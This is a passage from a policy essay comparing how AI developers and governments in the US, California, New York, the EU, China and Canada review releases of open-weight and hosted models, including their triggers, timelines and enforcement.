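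Repairing a fault in a model may take longer than finding it. OpenAI limited METR's recommendations on gpt-oss to what its staff could do within 14 working days, which is more than two calendar weeks. A developer that retrains a model must also repeat its safety tests, because retraining may cause other faults. Meta's 66 days left time to change the model, whereas an 11-day period like Kimi K3's leaves little time for more than small corrections.

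Announcing a fixed publication date weakens the review, because staff who find a serious problem late in the review have to persuade their managers to break a public promise. The developer could instead announce the tests the model must pass and publish the weights once it passes them. Customers would find this less convenient, but nobody would have to treat a delay as a failure.

### Commercial reasons to wait or publish

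A developer can profit from delaying the publication of a model's weights, because it decides who may sell access to the model while the weights are private. Once they are published, other companies can offer the model immediately, as seven did on the day Meta published Muse Spark Open. Releasing a model through an API first therefore gives the developer some time as the only seller, whether or not it also wants to look for faults.

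Engineering can also take time. Meta released Muse Spark Open with software tuned for several makes of chip, and OpenAI attributed gpt-oss's first delay to its research. Moonshot published a strong open model, Kimi K2, on the day OpenAI announced the second delay, which may have given OpenAI a competitive reason to improve its own model. There is no good evidence that this caused the delay, and the published safety study makes OpenAI's stated reason for it believable.

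Publishing weights can also benefit a developer commercially. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) notes that Meta originally used its open Llama models to set itself apart from companies that sell access to closed ones. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out that Meta did not mention open source at its product launch five days before the August announcement. The consultancy thinks Meta was reacting to events and had decided that wide distribution mattered more than control. Chinese developers had replaced Meta as the leading suppliers of open models.

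Axios' *Meta to open source versions of its next AI models* (2026) reported in April that Meta would keep some of its largest models closed. It interpreted this as a hedge, with open models attracting programmers and closed ones preserving an advantage where Meta thought it had one. The later releases fit that account. By the time Meta published Spark 1.2, it also had Muse Spark 1.3, built on the same base model. The open version's licence has limited commercial terms, so Meta kept some chance to charge for it.

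Muse Spark's high biological rating and Meta's wish to keep a competitive advantage would each explain why Meta withheld the weights in April, and the decision alone doesn't show which mattered more. A safety explanation is more convincing if a company gives up revenue, changes the model because of what it found, or stops a release that its sales staff want. The extra training for Muse Spark Open is some evidence of this kind. A delay is weaker evidence if the company sells API access to everyone in the meantime and then publishes the same model, though the delay may still help defenders.

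A safety review can be right even when the company has a commercial motive, but the motive affects how much a reader should trust judgements that the company could easily have made either way, such as where to set a threshold or when testing is sufficient.

### What a developer's own report can show

A detailed report on an open-weight model is easier to check than one on a closed model, because anyone with suitable hardware can repeat the tests, remove the safeguards and see whether the results agree. Japan's and America's AI institutes and several private laboratories, for example, tested GLM-5.3 within months of its release. A developer that exaggerates how safe its model is may therefore be caught. Correcting the report doesn't remove the copies already in circulation, but it can improve the next review.

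Outsiders can't reproduce a company's decision to publish weights. They may not know which tests the company dropped, what worried its staff or how close the decision was. Meta reserves the right to remove trade secrets from its reports and promises to explain the omissions only as far as it safely can. For gpt-oss, readers can check OpenAI's measurements but not the threshold, which OpenAI hasn't disclosed.

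A developer that chooses which test results to report after seeing them can mislead readers even if every reported number is true. Suppose a dangerous model has a 20% chance of looking safe on any one version of a test, and the developer tries five independent versions. The developer has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting at least one reassuring result, and can make the model look safe by reporting only that result. Zhang compares the remedy to medical trials, in which researchers write down their plan of analysis before they see the data. A developer could likewise publish its tests and passing scores in advance.

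Published reports also mostly cover models that passed review. If a company releases ten models and each report concludes that the risk was acceptable, readers can't tell whether the review was careful each time or was incapable of stopping a release. Zhang notes that companies' safety policies remain largely untested in practice and may not hold under pressure. Kolter's testimony about two formal delays is informative because it describes a review that changed what the company did. Developers could provide more evidence of this kind by listing the models they decided not to publish and explaining why.

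## How governments review releases

Government officials could see models that developers leave out of their published reports, but only if a law or an agreement gives them access before release. The rules differ most in what triggers a review, which can be a new model, a large change to an old one, the first offering in a territory, a rise in the number of users or a transfer abroad. Few rules trigger a review when a developer publishes the weights of a model it already hosts.

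### American testing agreements

No federal law in the United States requires developers in general to submit models for testing, so CAISI relies on agreements. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI made theirs in 2024 and have since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined on 5 May 2026. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests before and after release, some of them in classified settings. By that date, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

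Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with reduced safeguards or none. Testing this version helps in judging a release of weights, because it is closer to what an attacker could make from a downloaded copy. These tests still fall short of a malicious fine-tuning test.

The notice does not mention any event that would require a company to hand over a model, or any power to delay a release. It does not name Meta or NVIDIA, which both publish open-weight models. CAISI can test a public model without an agreement, as it did with GLM-5.2, but by then it is too late to influence the release.

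### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It directs officials to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking ability and has the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models are "covered frontier models". As written, the order would not cover a model that was dangerous only in biology.

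Under the order, a developer can voluntarily ask whether a model it is still building is covered, then give the government access and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get the model early. The government's access can last up to 30 days before the planned release to other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe it as up to 30 days before release. The government therefore reviews the model before there is any record of how outsiders use it. The order has no second review before the model moves from trusted partners to the general public, which is when its users change most.

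Under the order, its section on frontier models also cannot be read as authority to require a licence to develop or release a model. This limit applies only to that section, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export law to require a licence before foreigners could use two Anthropic models.

Nothing in the order separates open models from closed ones. That distinction came two months later.

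### The unpublished framework of August

On 4 August, officials presented AI companies with the framework that the order called for. They had not published it by 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders still didn't know, including which models it covers. Descriptions of it come from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a covered model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define the last two criteria, and it includes a statement that nothing in it restricts open models after their release. Officials from several agencies share the review. During the 30 days, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment with detailed access logs and limit its employees' use of it. Nolan (2026) notes in *Washington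 is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that earlier proposals often overlooked this internal use.

Officials reportedly asked for models as close to release as possible. They would then be testing nearly the same model that customers get, but the developer would have less time to change it. Thirty days include about 21 working days. If a repair takes 14 of them, as OpenAI allowed for METR's recommendations on gpt-oss, testers have about seven to find the problem.

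The reported definition also leaves unclear how to treat models that are hosted first and published later. Meta hosted Muse Spark 1.2 for two months before it published the weights, and Moonshot hosted Kimi K3 for 11 days before doing the same. Such models are closed when the review would take place and open soon afterwards. If a developer's plan to publish is enough to put a model outside the framework, the model would avoid review because its developer plans to make the release irreversible.

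Open-weight models are excluded for now, but officials told companies at the August meeting that they were considering adding them, as Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP*. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they didn't know whether they could submit a model voluntarily in the meantime. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval.

Critics from different political camps objected to the secrecy. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, accepted that officials might have to classify the benchmark but told Mitchell there was "no good reason to hide how the program works". In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not released the text.

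Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls the arrangement "de facto licensing". Companies can formally decline, but they may not feel free to, because the June order showed what officials could do to a hosted model within a day. Representative Lori Trahan co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act because she wants a civilian agency to do the work in public view. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before its term ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

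### The September accord

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the parties called it "morally binding" and that federal legislation could follow.

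The accord had no deadlines until December, when the companies accepted those listed in Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal safety team, announce a timetable for technical controls and hire an external auditor, whose work has no deadline. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and will aim to have an independent board committee meet to check compliance.

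These deadlines follow the calendar, so a company could meet them all and still release a model between them without any new check. The controls also mainly cover a developer's own systems. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the aim of ensuring that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". An auditor inside Meta could examine how the company monitors a hosted model, but not what people do with downloaded copies of Muse Spark Open. The auditor could still ask how Meta decided to publish the weights, if their contract allows it.

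### Chinese models and American law

The August framework works only for companies that want to stay on good terms with the US government. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy says it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen." Officials have considered several other tools, including formal advice against using Chinese models and restrictions based on supply-chain security. In 2025 they also considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if the companies guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

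Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department also considered adding several Chinese developers to its Entity List, and that Kimi K3's launch revived interest in restrictions. TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls* (2026) reports that there was no blanket ban on 28 July. In November the House committees were still recommending limits on federal contractors.

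The Entity List may be a poor fit for this purpose. Axios describes a listing as cutting off American access without a licence, but the list mainly restricts what others may supply to a listed company. Someone who downloads a file from that company is not exporting anything to it. A listing could deter American businesses from dealing with Moonshot without making it illegal for them to run Kimi K3 on their own machines. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that even an outright ban would be nearly impossible to enforce against downloads. Holding hosts liable looks more practical, since a large cloud company keeps records and has a lot to lose, but it would not affect a criminal's private copy.

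American export law treats published weights very differently from hosted ones. The Export Administration Regulations don't apply to most technology and software that anyone can obtain and freely pass on, and posting a file on a public website is one way to meet that condition. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule to control the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The rule exempted published weights, and the department abandoned the whole rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

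Under an export rule that exempts published material, a developer would need a licence to send a closed model's weights privately to one company in a restricted country, but not to post the same weights for everyone. The exemption makes sense for textbooks and scientific papers, but for a model with dangerous abilities, it removes control when the number of possible users is greatest. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are one possible example, because a large model is of little use to a group that can't get the hardware to run or retrain it.

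### "Substantially modified" models in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since 1 January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, including later fine-tuning by the developer. Developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy "a new frontier model" or "a substantially modified version" of one. The report must include the model's intended uses and supported languages. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

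The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Retraining a model to make it much better at hacking would presumably qualify, but it is less clear whether putting new filters around unchanged weights would. A developer doesn't have to file another report when an unchanged model leaves a pilot or enters a new country, because the model is neither new nor modified. The same seems to be true when a developer publishes the weights of a model it has already deployed through an API. The act defines deployment broadly enough to include letting others copy and modify a model, but it requires another report only if the model has changed, and publishing weights doesn't change them.

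A pilot can trigger the reporting duty, because deployment means making a model available to any third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A developer could plausibly describe many pilots as development or evaluation, which would delay the report until general release. That argument would be weaker for a commercial pilot with paying customers.

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights, but it applies only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Meta's framework uses the same threshold, which may exclude even a model as large as Muse Spark Open. The law also doesn't cover people who remove the safeguards from someone else's model, unless they use a comparable amount of computing power themselves.

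The act contains its own version of marginal risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers may disregard information that is available in a similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a large general-purpose AI model), such as a library book. They may not disregard information just because a rival's chatbot also provides it.

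SB 53 does not require developers to get state approval before a release. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have barred developers from deploying models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that replaced this ban with duties close to California's, including the phrase about substantially modified models. Large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident to the state, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. OpenAI has proposed that Congress write the New York and California laws, and a similar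 one from Illinois, into federal law and stop states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

### When a download enters the European market

The main trigger under the European Union's AI Act is "placing on the market", which means making a model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The act's preamble lists direct downloads and APIs as ways to do this, and the European Commission's guidelines give the example of uploading a model to a public repository. A company in Beijing or California can therefore place a model on the EU market by posting its weights on Hugging Face as part of its business, even if it has no office in the EU.

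This EU law is the clearest case of one that reviews a model because it has entered a new territory. The developer's duties begin when the model becomes available in the EU, even if it has already been on sale in America for a year. Because the law treats the whole EU as one territory, expanding from France to Estonia triggers no new duties, even if the model's safeguards are much weaker in Estonian.

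Some developers try to keep their models out of the EU, as Meta did when its licence for the multimodal Llama 3.2 models excluded Europeans. Under the guidelines, if a developer has clearly excluded the EU and another company builds the model into a product for Europeans anyway, that company takes on the developer's duties.

All providers of general-purpose models must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also write technical documentation, but the act exempts models from this requirement if they have a free and open-source licence and their weights and information about their design and use are public. Under the guidelines, a licence that forbids commercial use or requires large companies to buy separate permission doesn't qualify. Muse Spark Open's limits on commercial use might therefore disqualify it.

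The exemption ends if a model has systemic risk. The act presumes that a model does if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. A model like Muse Spark Open would reach the European threshold after about 40 trillion tokens of training. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will. It must then test the model (including with simulated attacks), reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a provider's duties only if the change uses more than about a third of the original training computation, which is far more than it takes to remove a model's refusals.

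The act has no specific trigger for publishing the weights of a model already on the market, but its code of practice comes close to providing one. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter agree to assess systemic risk before a model enters the market and to define points for lighter checks along the way, based on factors such as computing power, stage of development and number of users with access. They must update their report to the Commission if they have reason to think its justification no longer holds, which can happen when the model's abilities or use change materially. If they plan such a change, they must finish the update before making it. The code also requires safeguards suited to how the developer distributes the model, and gives initially withholding the weights as an example of staged access.

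A signatory that switched from hosting a powerful model to publishing its weights would almost certainly have to revise its report, because the old one would have relied on filters that no longer applied. Ending a pilot could also require a revision if the report had assumed a small group of users. But signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* confirms that neither the code nor the Commission's guidelines is binding, though they matter because only the Commission enforces these rules.

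Providers of models released since August 2025 have had these duties from the start, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate a model itself, and tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before a release, and a recall can't remove existing copies of published weights.

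### Public services and exports in China

China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, come closer to a licensing system. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people, in practice most public chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator can have a service taken offline. The rules don't cover internal use or products that the public can't reach.

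Technical requirements from 2024, which have since become a national standard, show what the assessment covers. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. The model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Most of the listed risks concern content, such as political subversion, discrimination and breaches of privacy, so passing is weak evidence about whether a model can build a working exploit.

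A 2018 rule on assessing online services requires providers to reassess a service if a significant increase in users greatly changes its power to influence or mobilise the public. The American and European laws have no such trigger. A new function or technology can also require reassessment under the rule. Ending a large pilot and releasing the same model more widely might therefore require a new assessment, although the concern is public opinion rather than the rare failures that a small pilot can miss.

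In China, publishing weights does not in itself count as offering a public service, so a developer could publish a model for foreign users without registering it. A company that downloads the model and offers a chatbot to people in China would have to register the chatbot.

Export controls may fill part of that gap. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October. The draft would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not foreigners' use of it through websites, apps or APIs. It would exempt technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future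 of Chinese AI* (2026).

The open-source exemption and the mention of simplified licensing cover different stages of a release. Kimi K3's weights are already public, so the exemption should apply to them. The mention of simplified licensing suggests that a developer might need permission to publish a restricted model's weights for the first time. If the final rules work that way, China would review the publication of weights as an event in its own right. Officials would probably judge it mainly by China's interests, although the ministry lists preventing misuse among its aims.

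### Canada's rule on changes of scope

Rules for governments' own use of AI can be tied more closely to changes in where a system is used. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal departments that use software to make or help make administrative decisions about people outside the government. Before putting a system into production, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the results. The assessment is a questionnaire that sorts systems into four levels by their possible effect on the environment and on people's rights, health and finances. The department must update it on a schedule and whenever the system's functionality or scope changes.

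In 2018, Canada's immigration department began pilots of software that sorted visitor visa applications from China and India. In 2022, it extended the sorting to applications from all other countries. That is a change of scope even if the software works the same way, because a rule learned from Indian applications may sort Nigerian ones poorly.

The directive sets stricter requirements for systems at higher levels. From the second level up, outside experts must review the system, and a system at the fourth level needs approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government spending and administration. The same rules apply whether the department rents a closed model or runs one it has downloaded. The directive works because the government is the user and can decide not to switch the system on. No one can make that decision for all the users of a publicly released model,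 though a hospital network or a bank could apply the same rules to itself.

### Does review fall on the wrong releases?

The main criticism of the American approach is that it scrutinizes most closely the models that a developer can still withdraw. The invented figures used earlier to compare publishing now with waiting illustrate how much this could matter. A model has a 5% chance of a serious flaw, and a review has a 60% chance of finding it. The flaw would cause $500 million of harm in published weights or $5 million a month on an API. Suppose that, without a review, the host would discover the flaw after four months, when it had caused $20 million of harm.

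benefit of reviewing the open release = 0.05 × 0.6 × $500 million = $15 million

benefit of reviewing the hosted release = 0.05 × 0.6 × $20 million = $0.6 million

On these numbers, a government with time for only one review should review the open release, because that review is worth 25 times as much. But the calculation assumes that the two models are equally capable, and in December 2026 the best closed models are still months ahead of the best open ones. Reviewing the first model with a new dangerous ability can be more valuable than reviewing an open model that only repeats existing abilities, particularly if the review gives defenders a head start. A flaw in a hosted model can also cause a disaster before anyone shuts the model down.

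Defenders of the exclusion reply that a voluntary scheme can't recall weights or bind foreign developers, and they are right about foreign developers. A source told Axios that China "doesn't care" about staying in the US government's good graces. CAISI and its British counterpart were able to test Kimi K3 before Moonshot released the weights because the API was already open, but they had no power to delay the release.

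The second part of the reply is weaker. Nobody can recall published weights under a compulsory scheme either, which is a reason to review models before publication. That part also doesn't explain why the framework leaves out American open-weight models. Meta, NVIDIA, Google and OpenAI have all published weights and signed the September accord, so the government could at least have invited them to submit such models. Meta could have submitted Muse Spark Open during the 66 days between promising and releasing it.

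A better reason for caution is that a 30-day review might send customers to Chinese models that face no such delay. Zuckerberg thinks a delay of that length could cost the United States its lead. The exemption could also help Chinese developers. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former White House adviser, told Axios that the framework's treatment of open models might give them a "boost". Nobody outside the government can judge these effects well while the framework is secret.

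Europe's law partly avoids the problem because it applies to foreign developers who do business there, and its fines give them a reason to comply. It is harder to enforce against a laboratory with no European revenue that posts its weights on an American website. Only the developer's own government can reliably require a review before publication, which is why Amodei wants mandatory tests to be global. For a Chinese laboratory, China's export rules might eventually provide such a review, but they would not require officials to share the results with other countries where people download the model.

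| Rules | What starts a review | Who reviews | Can officials stop the release? | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements | The developer provides a model, before or after release | CAISI, with other agencies | No | Not mentioned in the notice; CAISI also tests public models |
| Order 14409 and the August framework | The developer volunteers a covered model, up to 30 days before trusted partners get it | Officials from several agencies; the NSA director decides what is covered | No | Reportedly excluded |
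| September accord | Fixed dates, whatever the company releases | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No | No separate rule reported |
| US export law | Export of controlled technology, or its release to a foreigner | Commerce Department | Yes, by refusing a licence | Generally outside the rules once public |
| California's SB 53 | A new or substantially modified frontier model | The developer; the attorney general enforces | No | Same duties as closed models |
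| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | As in California | The developer; state officials enforce | No | Same duties as closed models |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | First offer in the EU; for signatories, also material changes later | The developer, then the Commission | No prior approval, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | Partly exempt, unless the model has systemic risk |
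| China's rules on public services | Launch to the public, major new functions, or growth in users that changes a service's influence | The provider, then the internet regulator | Yes | Publishing weights alone is not a trigger |
| China's draft export controls | Transfer of a listed technology abroad | Commerce ministry | Yes, by refusing a licence | Exempt if already public; simplified licensing for open-source exports |
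| Canada's directive | First use by a federal department, or a change of function or scope | The department, with outside experts at higher levels | Yes, but only for the government's own use | Same duties as closed models |
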